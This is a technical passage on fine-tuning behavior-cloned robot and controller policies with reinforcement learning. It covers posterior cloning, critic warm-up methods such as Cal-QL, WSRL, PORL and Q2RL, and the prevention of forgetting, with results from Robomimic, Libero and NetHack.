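For continuous actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues start from an expert whose actions in a given state follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ. If the mean itself has a prior standard deviation of 1, then after n recorded actions in that state its remaining variance is

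$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}$$

The posterior policy adds noise with this variance to the clone's actions. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1 after one recorded action and 0.02 after 25.

Real recordings seldom contain exactly the same continuous state twice, so the practical method estimates the uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task:

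1. Make K new datasets by drawing demonstrations at random from the original set, with replacement. Some demonstrations appear several times in a new dataset and others not at all.
2. Fit a separate network f_k to each dataset by squared error.
3. In each recorded state, measure how much the K predictions disagree:

$$\Sigma(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(s)-\bar f(s)\big)\big(f_k(s)-\bar f(s)\big)^{\!\top}$$

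4. Train the final policy on the original recordings, but add fresh noise with covariance Σ(s) to the recorded action each time it comes up in training. A multiplier, typically 1, sets the overall strength.

The networks agree in regions that many demonstrations pass through, and the noise there is close to zero. If only one or two demonstrations pass through a region, each network's prediction depends on whether its dataset happened to include them.

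The final policy must be able to represent a distribution of actions, as a diffusion policy can, because a network trained with squared error would average the noise away and end up as an ordinary clone. The noise changes only the training targets, so it adds alternative actions in the states already recorded. It doesn't push the system into new states, as noise added while the expert is running the system does.

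### Experiments with simulated and real robot arms

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method in two simulators with human demonstrations. In Robomimic, an arm picks up a block (Lift), moves a can (Can) or fits a tool onto a square peg (Square). In Libero, they trained one policy on 16 kitchen tasks with 25 demonstrations each. They compared plain cloning and posterior cloning with a version that adds the same amount of noise to the recorded actions in every state.

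One way they improved these policies was a form of best-of-N. They ran each policy 1,000 or 2,000 times, labeled every episode as a success or a failure, and trained a critic on the results. Then the policy proposed N actions in each state, and the robot executed the one with the highest estimated value. The policy's weights stay fixed, so the method can only choose among actions the policy already produces. The table gives success rates in percent after 1,000 and 2,000 rollouts.

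| Task | Plain cloning | Fixed noise | Posterior noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4 / 68.1 | 61.5 / 76.1 | 74.2 / 81.3 |
| Can | 70.3 / 76.9 | 77.9 / 82.4 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Square | 44.8 / 54.4 | 48.1 / 54.2 | 52.4 / 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 33.1 / 36.3 | 43.1 / 47.6 | 55.1 / 63.4 |

Posterior noise did best everywhere except on Can after 1,000 rollouts, where fixed noise led by 2.9 points, about one standard error. Its advantage over fixed noise was clearest on Libero. On the Robomimic tasks, fixed noise often gave much of the benefit with far less work, although Wagenmaker and colleagues tried several noise levels and reported the best.

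Before selection, the three kinds of policy were within about three points of one another on each Robomimic task and on Libero as a whole, so the added noise did little or no harm. The plain clone started at 71.0 percent on Lift, so selection apparently made it worse. Most of the 14.8-point gap on Lift after 1,000 rollouts comes from that decline, since the posterior policy improved by only 4.5 points.

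A further test on Lift helps to explain the gain. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the critic on 2,000 rollouts from either the plain clone or the posterior policy, then used it to choose among each policy's actions. Success was higher with the posterior policy's actions in both cases. When the critic was trained on the clone's rollouts, success was 68.1 percent with the clone's actions and 82.7 percent with the posterior policy's. When it was trained on the posterior policy's rollouts, the figures were 29.4 and 81.3 percent.

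The posterior policy thus helped by proposing better candidates, which supports the claim that a policy restricted to the clone's actions is limited. The clone's rollouts were enough to train a good critic here, so this result does not show that they contain too little information, as they do in the three-action example.

Posterior cloning also helped methods that learn continuously from new trials. One of them, DSRL, trains a second policy to choose the starting noise from which a diffusion policy generates its action. With posterior cloning, DSRL needed about half as many samples to reach 75 percent success on Lift and Can, and the gain on Square was larger. On seven Libero tasks, it learned efficiently with the posterior policy but failed with the other two. DPPO, a version of PPO that changes the diffusion policy's weights, needed about half as many samples on Square with posterior cloning.

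These gains depend on the number of demonstrations. The DSRL policies for Lift, Can and Square were trained on only 5, 10 and 30 demonstrations, respectively. With 50 demonstrations on Square, plain cloning did as well as posterior cloning. But the best-of-N policies for Can and Square were trained on 300 demonstrations from several people and still benefited from the noise, so the noise doesn't stop helping at any fixed number of demonstrations.

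The researchers recorded ten demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a toy corn cob in a pot. They then applied best-of-N with 100 rollouts per task and tested each policy 20 times. The plain clone improved from 3 successes to 5, and the posterior policy from 7 to 13. When the task was picking up a banana, the plain clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior policy from 4 to 16. With so few tests, the banana result could be due to chance. The researchers also tried several settings for each policy and reported the best, which probably inflates both policies' results.

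### When independent noise is not enough

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, tested posterior cloning on tasks outside the demonstrations. They measured coverage as the share of starting positions from which at least one of K attempts succeeded. When a simulated arm had to move a cube from positions absent from the data, plain and posterior cloning both had zero coverage at every K tested. After fine-tuning with DSRL, the two still performed about equally.

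Hong and colleagues blame the way the noise varies from one decision to the next. After 25 independent random pushes of equal size, an arm is typically about five pushes away from its intended path, whereas 25 pushes in the same direction would move it 25 away. Reaching a cube in a new place requires a consistent change of direction. The noise also comes from disagreement in recorded states, so the spread of actions in other states depends on how the final network extrapolates.

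Their alternative adds noise to the policy's inputs during pre-training and also gives the network the noise level. At zero noise, the network acts as an ordinary clone. At the highest level, the noisy input carries no information, so the network samples from all the actions in the data. At levels in between, it samples action sequences from similar situations in the data. During fine-tuning, a second policy chooses the noise level at each step. The method reached nearly 100 percent success on the cube task. On three real-robot tasks, it achieved near-perfect success in under an hour each, while DSRL with an ordinary clone performed poorly.

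Borrowing works only if the data contains the needed action. In the scalar example from the section on state coverage, all recorded actions lie between −0.09 and 0.09. At x = 0.5 the controller would apply −0.45, and no amount of input noise can produce that action from the recordings.

A simpler way to preserve variety is to stop cloning earlier. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) measured how often a diffusion-type clone proposed an action with an estimated value close to what the demonstrations achieved from the same state. This became less frequent as cloning continued. Versions from the middle of training were the easiest to fine-tune, because they still proposed good actions often and their bad actions had become less varied.

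More varied demonstrations are not always better, though. On Transport, a long manipulation task, Sun and Song found that demonstrations from people of mixed skill produced a better clone than demonstrations from skilled people, but a worse policy after fine-tuning. The mixed-skill clone's bad actions were more scattered, which probably made them harder to correct.

Training several clones is another option. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) found that three policies trained on the same actions together produced much more varied actions than one policy alone. So the data alone don't explain why a single clone's actions are so narrow.

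Variety in actions matters most at the start of fine-tuning, because training then concentrates on what works. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) compared a large pre-trained robot model before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting situations. Success rose from 41 to 75 percent, and the overall range of behavior narrowed, but the successful attempts became more varied. Many of the solutions had probably been too rare before reinforcement learning to appear in a limited number of attempts.

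### What coverage means for a deterministic controller

Both examples where cloning fails need an expert that acts at random, but PID, LQR and predictive controllers normally give one action per state. If the number of possible actions is finite, a clone that copies action frequencies has perfect coverage in every recorded state, because a single recording is enough for it to give the controller's action a probability of 1.

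The posterior formula does harm in this case. After three recordings it would reduce the probability of the correct action from 1 to 4/7, because it is based on the assumption that the expert may act at random. An engineer who knows that the controller is deterministic can drop that assumption, and one recording is then enough to identify the correct action. The same is true of the continuous version, where the added noise disappears after one recorded action when σ = 0.

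The definition doesn't work for continuous actions, because a policy that samples from a continuous distribution gives any exact action zero probability. A more useful measure is the probability that the clone's action falls within some tolerance of the controller's. Suppose the clone's average action is off by 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.02.

| Standard deviation of the clone's action | Chance of falling within the tolerance |
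|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% |

The clone is most likely to try the action it needs when the spread of its sampled actions is about equal to its error. If each of six actuators is off by 0.1, even that spread gets all six within tolerance only about once in a million tries.

Even for a deterministic controller, the ensemble can therefore help estimate how far the network may be off between recordings. But the networks can agree and still be wrong. In the scalar example, nearest-neighbor clones fitted to resampled recordings would all make nearly the same large error at x = 0.5, so their disagreement, and therefore the noise, would be tiny.

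A deterministic controller's actions can also look random given only the clone's input. This happens with a PID controller if the input leaves out past errors, when an engineer pools recordings from differently tuned controllers, or when operators sometimes override the controller. A needed action may then be rare for a given input, and the argument for posterior cloning applies again unless the engineer can add the missing information to the input.

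Covering the controller's actions does not ensure that fine-tuning will improve on the controller. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe coverage as necessary in some cases and leave open what would be sufficient. One difficulty is that a reward may depend on several rare actions in a row. If it depends on five, and the policy takes each with probability 0.1, only about one attempt in 100,000 will earn it.

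A policy must also take actions that a deterministic controller does not take if it is to outperform that controller. Chen and colleagues assume that the training data contain good answers to the later task with at least some probability, because otherwise pre-training is unlikely to make the model produce them. Recordings of a single deterministic controller fail this condition wherever an action better than the controller's exists. The engineer then has to add other actions, for example by choosing the size and direction of the exploration noise. Recordings from several controllers with different but safe tunings would supply some of these actions before fine-tuning begins.

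## Value estimates for states the demonstrations never showed

Even when the clone tries the action it needs, fine-tuning makes that action more likely only if the critic estimates its value correctly. Cloning doesn't train a critic, so the critic's first estimates are usually poor, and a good clone often gets worse early in fine-tuning.

### Where the critic's error enters the policy gradient

Let e(s, a) be the error in the critic's estimate of the advantage A(s, a). The policy then changes along

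$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta},\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(A(s,a)+\underbrace{e(s,a)}_{\text{critic error}}\big)\Big]$$

Training therefore raises the probability of an action the critic overrates, just as it does for a good one. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels on average, because the actions' probabilities must add up to one. But a critic with random weights makes errors that differ arbitrarily between actions, and these do not cancel.

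In PPO, the critic estimates V(s), the future reward to expect from a state. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

An error in V_φ(s_t) cancels on average because it doesn't depend on the action, but an error in V_φ(s_{t+1}) does not cancel, because the action affects which state comes next. An action that leads to an overrated state is therefore overrated too. Adding up the actual rewards to the end of the episode avoids this bias, but the result is noisier. If the clone's return is about 100 and the untrained critic predicts 0, every sampled action looks about 100 better than expected. One update can then raise the probability of whichever actions the batch contained.

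SAC and TD3 are more exposed to critic errors because they move the policy directly toward the actions with the highest estimated value. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 too high on average. Choosing that action may take the system into states where the critic has no training data and its errors are larger. Those errors spread backward to earlier states through the critic's training targets. New experience corrects an overestimate only after the policy has visited the overrated states and lost reward there.

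### Demonstrations that contain only successes

Training the critic on the demonstrations does not solve this if all the demonstrations succeed. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *PIRLNav* that such a critic would be too optimistic. Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, with no discounting. Every recorded state then has a value of 1, so a critic that outputs 1 everywhere fits the data perfectly, even though it is wrong about states from which the policy always fails.

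The scalar example has the same problem when the reward at every step is −x². If the controller starts at x = 0.1, the edge of the demonstrated range, its rewards add up to about −0.011. A critic that extends this value outward would also assign −0.011 to x = 0.5. But the nearest-neighbor clone cannot recover from 0.5, and its rewards over the next ten steps alone add up to −3.4.

In *COG*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed that failed and irrelevant attempts can supply the missing values. They trained a simulated robot arm to take an object out of a drawer. The task data were 300,000 steps with the drawer already open and a reward of 1 for success. With these data alone, the arm succeeded in 98 percent of trials with an open drawer and in none with a closed one. No recorded path led from a closed drawer to the reward, so the critic's value for that state was zero or arbitrary.

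Singh and colleagues then added 1.5 million steps from weak scripted controllers that opened drawers and moved objects, often unsuccessfully. They gave all these steps a reward of zero, and none showed the arm taking the object out. But some attempts ended with the drawer open, a state that the task data also contained, so the critic could use that state's value to estimate the values of the states before it. If success is ten steps away from the open drawer and γ is 0.99, the open drawer is worth 0.90. A closed drawer 20 steps earlier is then worth 0.74. When the drawer started closed, the success rate rose from 0 to 68 percent, while cloning all the data achieved 23 percent.

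After 500 to 4,000 further episodes of online training, success exceeded 90 percent from every starting condition. Fine-tuning a clone with SAC did substantially worse, probably because the clone started at a lower level and its critic had to learn from scratch. *COG* suggests that plant logs of start-ups and upsets could be useful, as long as some of them end in states that the task data cover. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) also separates the two uses of data, using failures to help train the value estimates while the policy copies only successes.

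### Freezing the policy while the critic learns

Ramrakhya and colleagues took a different approach and trained the critic on the clone's own episodes. Their simulated robot searches unfamiliar houses for an object such as a bed, choosing from a short list of movements. Fine-tuning has three phases:

1. Freeze the clone and run it for 8 million steps, training only the critic on the results.
2. Over the next 4 million steps, raise the policy's learning rate from zero and lower the critic's.
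3. Train both at the same low rate.

A policy cloned from 20,000 human demonstrations succeeded in 52.0 percent of episodes. When fine-tuning started with an untrained critic, the success rate dropped quickly at first and ended at 53.6 percent after 300 million steps. Training the critic first raised the final success rate to 56.7 percent, and the gradual transition raised it to 61.9 percent, so most of the benefit of fine-tuning depended on how it began. Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the clone, and no separate phase for the critic, reached 59.7 percent.

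A trained critic did not make up for unsuitable demonstrations. Ramrakhya and colleagues also cloned shortest paths from a planner that had the full map of each house. They matched this policy with one cloned from human demonstrations, so that both succeeded about 48 percent of the time in the training houses. After fine-tuning, the policy cloned from human demonstrations succeeded 66.1 percent of the time in new houses, and the one cloned from the planner 43.6 percent. The planner never had to search, so its paths contained no examples of searching.

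Eight million steps are affordable in a simulator, but at one step per second they would take a real plant about three months.

### Values that are too low

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the offline reinforcement learning method behind *COG*, trains both policy and critic on recordings that include rewards. To avoid overrating actions outside the data, it lowers their value estimates. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that this can also cause an initial drop in performance. Suppose the pre-trained policy's usual action is worth 10, but the critic rates it at 2. Exploration then tries an action worth 5, and the critic learns its true value. The critic now rates the worse action higher, so the policy switches to it.

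Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, limits how far the estimates can fall. Let D be the recordings, μ the policy that produced them and V_μ(s) the future reward that μ earns from state s. The critic is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;V_\mu(s)$$

for every recorded state. To encourage this, the method adds the following term to the critic's usual loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\,V_\mu(s)\}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

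α sets the strength of the term. Without the maximum, this is CQL's term, which lowers Q for the policy's actions and raises it for recorded ones. With the maximum, the term stops lowering Q for the policy's actions once it falls below V_μ. If μ earned 8 in the example above, the critic's estimate for the usual action would be about 8 or more, and the action worth 5 would no longer look better.

Across 11 simulated tasks, fine-tuning raised the average score from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL and from 42 to 71 with CQL. In a further test that closely resembles cloning a controller, the recordings came from a scripted controller that always walked a four-legged robot through a maze from the same start to the same goal. CQL's performance dropped when fine-tuning began and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied recordings, the two methods did about equally well. *FORCE* (2026) applies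 Cal-QL to expert demonstrations before fine-tuning large robot models.

Cal-QL normally keeps training on the old recordings during fine-tuning. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without them. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell to almost zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's also fell, then recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level. The drops come from a downward spiral in the critic's value estimates. These estimates are too low for the unfamiliar states and actions reached in the first online episodes, and the low values then spread backward to states the policy does visit.

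Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), runs the frozen pre-trained policy for 5,000 steps before fine-tuning and puts the results in the replay buffer. It then fine-tunes with ordinary SAC and an ensemble of ten critics, without the old recordings. On a real robot arm, a policy pre-trained with Cal-QL inserted a peg in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. A method that started from random weights but kept the old recordings had no successes after 50 minutes.

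Even with the warm-up, WSRL's performance in simulation dipped before it recovered. Zhou and colleagues argue that some dip may be unavoidable because the data change when the policy starts acting and because, on some tasks, a tiny change in the action makes a large difference to the reward. They regard a permanent loss as more serious. A wrong critic can cause one, but so can interference within the network, which can erase skills.

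### Fine-tuning when only the policy is available

An engineer who has cloned a controller has no offline critic to warm up. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, argue that this may be an advantage. They paired a pre-trained HalfCheetah policy that scored 48 with several critics. Three critics came from different stages of an ordinary SAC run, when that run's policy scored 12, 42 and 52. All three led to faster improvement and a better final policy than a critic pre-trained with Cal-QL. The weakest caused an initial drop in performance, but the policy recovered quickly.

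After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the Cal-QL critic still underestimated values outside the original data. A policy is unlikely to try actions that its critic undervalues, so it collects little of the data that would correct those estimates. Overestimates reduce reward early on, but they are more likely to correct themselves.

Xiao and colleagues' method, PORL, starts with a randomly initialized critic and a frozen pre-trained policy. During a short initial stage, the policy chooses most actions, and a small share, for example 10 percent, are random. The critic trains on the resulting data, with 16 updates per step, before ordinary SAC begins. Without the initial stage, the policy performed poorly and failed completely on hard tasks. An initial stage of 5,000 steps helped but was too short for the best results. The random actions mattered most when the pre-trained policy behaved narrowly,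 as is likely when it clones a single controller.

PORL also fine-tuned cloned policies on three manipulation tasks that rewarded only success. Performance dropped at first, then recovered quickly and converged to the best possible success rates. Training the critic 16 times per step instead of four made the drop smaller. The drop disappeared with an added cloning term that kept the policy close to the actions in the replay buffer, so it is avoidable on at least some tasks. But this term could also limit the final performance, and when it covered only the latest 20,000 steps, training later collapsed.

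*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) describes a mechanism that could explain the collapse. Once the old data are gone, continued cloning fits the policy to its own recent experience. Its actions become less varied, which leaves the critic with too little useful exploration. In their experiments, freezing the cloned part of the policy worked better.

### A critic fitted to the clone's own returns

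Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, provide the most direct comparison of fine-tuning with and without a prepared critic. They tested 15 simulated tasks with continuous actions, from balancing a pendulum to walking and pushing objects. The experts were reinforcement learning agents whose training they had stopped at 65 percent of a target return, which left room for improvement. The method works as follows:

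1. Clone the expert by squared error.
2. Run the clone and record the discounted reward G_t that follows each state s_t.
3. Fit the critic by minimizing (V_φ(s_t) − G_t)² over these states.
4. Fine-tune both networks with PPO until the policy reaches the target return.

The critic trains on the clone's returns rather than the expert's because the clone only approximates the expert and may get less reward from the same state. The method also continues some rollouts past the normal end of an episode, so that the time limit doesn't lower the critic's estimates of future reward. During fine-tuning, it freezes part of the policy network, while the rest still receives the full state.

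The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, needed to reach the target, counting both demonstrations and rollouts. It covers all six tasks where PPO succeeded from random weights within a million steps, plus Walker2D and Humanoid.

| Task | No pre-training | Actor only | Actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 588 | 87.0 | 30.9 |
| Ant | 544 | 191.0 | 98.7 |
| Humanoid standup | 405 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
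| Reacher | 272 | 196.8 | 58.7 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 115 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Inverted pendulum | 27.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Walker2D | not reached | 190.6 | 56.1 |
| Humanoid | not reached | 52.1 | 53.1 |

On the six tasks where training from scratch succeeded, Kernbach and colleagues report that actor-only pre-training reduced the number of steps by an average of 69.0 percent, though the step counts in their table give an average closer to 73 percent. On the other nine tasks, PPO from scratch missed the target, while the cloned actor reached it in 52,000 to 210,000 steps. On 11 of the 15 tasks, the clone had trained on at most 1,000 recorded steps, so the demonstrations must have missed most states. This is the strongest evidence that pre-training can help a great deal despite poor coverage and an untrained critic.

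On Ant and Walker2D, the return of the policy with only a pre-trained actor still fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps. Pre-training the critic as well reduced this drop in some environments. On Walker2D, it cut PPO training from 190,000 steps to 6,000 but required 49,500 steps of rollouts. Across all 15 tasks, adding the critic reduced the total steps by 30.9 percent compared with actor-only pre-training. It also beat a version of the frozen-actor method from *PIRLNav* on 13 tasks, with an average reduction of 20.5 percent in total steps.

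Three tasks did not benefit from critic pre-training: Humanoid, Humanoid standup and the inverted double pendulum. Kernbach and colleagues note that the two humanoid tasks have far more state variables than the others, but this does not explain the pendulum result. On all three tasks, PPO needed the same number of steps with or without the pre-trained critic, so the entire loss came from the rollouts. PPO needed only 500 steps on the pendulum, so pre-training could save almost nothing there.

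The size of the benefit may not carry over to a real controller. The step counts leave out the trial runs used to tune each method's settings. They also leave out the training of the experts, which is reasonable when a controller already exists. It is unclear whether the actor-only version had the partly frozen network. That feature alone saved 22.1 percent in a separate test, so the critic may account for less than the full 30.9 percent.

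### Deriving values from the clone's probabilities

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, estimate a value for each action from the clone itself. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that the demonstrator chose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). It follows that

$$\hat Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\alpha H(s)$$

where H(s) is the entropy of the clone's actions in state s, a measure of how spread out they are. The method estimates V(s) from the rewards in a few of the clone's own episodes. For a single action with a normal distribution, the formula becomes

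$$\hat Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\left(\frac12-\frac{(a-\mu_\theta(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The estimated value is highest at the clone's average action and falls with the square of the distance from it, so an untried action gets a low value instead of an arbitrary one.

The assumption is questionable for a clone of a PID or predictive controller. If the engineer chose σ as exploration noise, the formula uses that choice as a measure of how much a deviation harms performance. A small σ would make every deviation seem harmful, even where the plant barely responds to it.

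During fine-tuning, Q2RL keeps the clone and trains a second policy beside it. A frozen copy of the estimated Q rates the clone's proposed action, and a second critic, which continues to learn, rates the new policy's proposal. The robot executes the action with the higher rating. An ablation showed that this choice between the two policies was critical to performance. With the choice in place, Q2RL performed about as well whether the second critic started from the estimated Q or from random weights, but Dodeja and colleagues still started it from the estimate because that made early behavior safer.

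They tested Q2RL on a real robot arm, using policies cloned from 50 to 100 human demonstrations. After one to two hours of online training, the success rate rose 1.4-fold to 100 percent for inserting a peg, rose 3.75-fold for assembling a pipe, and doubled for a sorting task with more objects than the demonstrations showed. An earlier method, which used a single random critic to choose between the two policies, matched Q2RL on the peg task when it also had the demonstrations. It never succeeded on the other two tasks, and it twice pushed hard enough to trigger a fault in the robot. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials with the best saved version of the policy, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

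### Whether to pre-train the critic on old data

Kernbach and colleagues' results support preparing the critic, but Dong and colleagues found little or no benefit from pre-training it on expert data. On six simulated manipulation tasks, they fine-tuned the same policy with either a pre-trained or a randomly initialized critic. The pre-trained critic sometimes did harm, and any early lead disappeared as training continued. They explain that it learns the value of actions if the clone chooses every later action, whereas fine-tuning needs their value under a better policy. These values differed even when the clone succeeded almost every time.

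The two findings are compatible. PPO's critic should estimate the value of the current policy, which at the start of fine-tuning is the clone, and Kernbach and colleagues trained their critic to estimate the clone's value. Dong and colleagues used a method that learns from old data and keeps choosing the actions with the highest estimated value, so their critic had to rank actions that the demonstrations rarely or never contained.

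Dong and colleagues filled the replay buffer with episodes from several policies cloned from the same data, which gave the critic more alternatives to compare. Performance averaged 1.26 times that of ordinary critic pre-training. *S3AC* (2026) reports a similar benefit for language models, where a critic pre-trained on the outputs of several policies was more accurate early on than one pre-trained only on the starting policy's outputs.

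In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also discard the offline critic but keep the recordings. They clone the policy, then train a new critic on the old data for a short warm-up, about 0.5 percent of all training steps. On eight groups of simulated tasks, this generally matched or beat keeping the offline critic. On one set of puzzles, the success rate was about 70 percent, compared with less than 40 percent when the offline critic was kept. Results generally improved when they let the new critic change the policy during the warm-up, which *PIRLNav* does not do.

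A broader range of recordings can make an offline critic more useful. Zhou and colleagues found that their offline critic sped up fine-tuning most in mazes, where the data covered many states, and gave no additional benefit in some other domains. But training on many tasks did not give a critic a lasting advantage in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026). A critic pre-trained on 64 tasks began well on new objects and scenes, but one trained from scratch caught up within one iteration and then overtook it.

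### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they need from the recordings and how many steps they run before the policy changes.

| Method | Rewards in the recordings | Failed or mixed-quality trajectories | Extra steps before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COG | needed for the task data | needed for new starting states | none |
| PIRLNav | not needed | not needed | 8 million |
| Cal-QL | needed | helpful | none |
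| WSRL | needed | helpful | 5,000 |
| PORL | not needed | not needed | more than 5,000 on hard tasks |
| Actor-critic pre-training | not needed | not needed | 1,000 to 49,500 |
| Q2RL | not needed | not needed | a few episodes |

Rewards are often easy to add to a controller's recordings, because engineers can calculate them for each step afterward. Failures are harder to obtain from a controller that works well. Dodeja and colleagues showed that the lack of failures matters, using a simulated kitchen task with 19 demonstrations, all successful. CQL, Cal-QL and WSRL performed poorly on it and did not improve on the cloned policy, even with online training.

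Methods that run the clone first therefore suit a cloned controller better. The rollouts give the critic data on where the clone fails, and the controller's performance during them is predictable because the policy does not change. Q2RL also needs the probability of each action, which diffusion policies do not readily provide. Without added noise, however, the rollouts contain only states that the clone reaches, so the critic becomes unreliable again once the policy reaches other states. Adding noise to the rollouts, as PORL does, and keeping later policy updates small both reduce this risk.

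## Forgetting: losing skill in states not visited early in fine-tuning

Even with a reliable critic, a policy can lose skill in states that the demonstrations covered well. If fine-tuning does not visit those states early, updates from other states can worsen the policy's actions in them before it reaches them again. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that this is a common reason why fine-tuning loses the benefits of pre-training.

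The states of a task can be divided into near and far. Near states are easy to reach from the start of an episode, so the policy visits them constantly. It reaches far states only once it can get past the near ones. In a chemical plant, start-up might be near and steady production far.

Forgetting can then begin with either of two gaps. In a state coverage gap, the pre-trained policy performs well in far states but never learned what to do in near ones. Wołczyk and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can pick up and place objects but now has to open a drawer first. While it learns to open the drawer, it forgets how to pick and place. So leaving near states out of the demonstrations can damage the policy's skill in far states that the demonstrations included.

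In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can handle the whole task. Its errors compound, so it seldom reaches the far states. Suppose a network has copied a controller from recordings of complete batches but mishandles the heating phase, so most of its own batches end there. During fine-tuning, the network would learn to heat correctly but gradually lose its skill in the reaction phase.

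### How an update in one state changes the action in another

A network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves its action in one state can worsen its action in another. This is called interference, and a toy task from Wołczyk and colleagues is small enough to show it exactly. An agent on a line has to walk M steps to the right, pick up an apple and walk back. It earns 1 for each step in the right direction and −1 for each step in the wrong one. It observes only a number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability

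$$\pi(\text{right}\mid o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wo+b)}}$$

Pre-training teaches the agent only the way back. If c = 0.5 and training moves the weights from zero to w = −2 and b = −4, the agent steps left 99.3 percent of the time on the way back, as it should, but also about 95 percent of the time on the way out.

Fine-tuning begins with the way out, where each update raises b and lowers w by half as much. When the agent has learned to step right 95 percent of the time on the way out, the weights are w = −4.4 and b = 0.8, and it steps left on the way back only 80 percent of the time. If it practices the way out until it steps right 99.3 percent of the time, its chance of stepping left on the way back falls to 55 percent.

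The damage depends on how the two situations look to the agent. With c = 2, the same calculation gives the opposite result, and learning the way out improves the way back. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small. It was also worse when the apple was far away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part it already knew.

### Four ways to retain the old policy

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four methods of retaining skill. Let π_* be the pre-trained policy and θ_* its weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most in pre-training:

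$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{*,i})^2$$

F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared gradient, with respect to weight i, of the log-probability of the policy's actions, so it is large if a small change in that weight would change the actions a lot.

Two other methods penalize changes in the actions instead. The first stores a set B of states from pre-training and keeps cloning the old policy there. The second, kickstarting, matches the old policy in the states that the learner is visiting now:

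$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big],\qquad L_{\text{KS}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For normal distributions with the same fixed spread, both the KL divergence and the log-loss reduce to a squared error, so the two penalties differ only in the states where they apply.

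The fourth method, episodic memory, keeps transitions from pre-training in the replay buffer and prevents new data from overwriting them. It adds no penalty. The method suits SAC but not PPO, which has no replay buffer.

### NetHack and the imperfect cloning gap

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for each playthrough. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had trained to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, using 115 billion transitions from its play. The network averaged 5,218 points with the Human Monk character but seldom left the first level, whereas AutoAscend regularly went deeper.

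Before fine-tuning the clone with a parallel version of PPO, they trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen, so an untrained critic is unlikely to explain the results. The table gives averages over 1,000 games for the final policy from each run.

| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
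| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning on old states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning erased almost everything the clone had learned, while kickstarting doubled the clone's NetHack score and set a record for neural networks at the time. Research on the game has since moved to new methods. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) used 30 billion frames to train agents that divide the game into subtasks.

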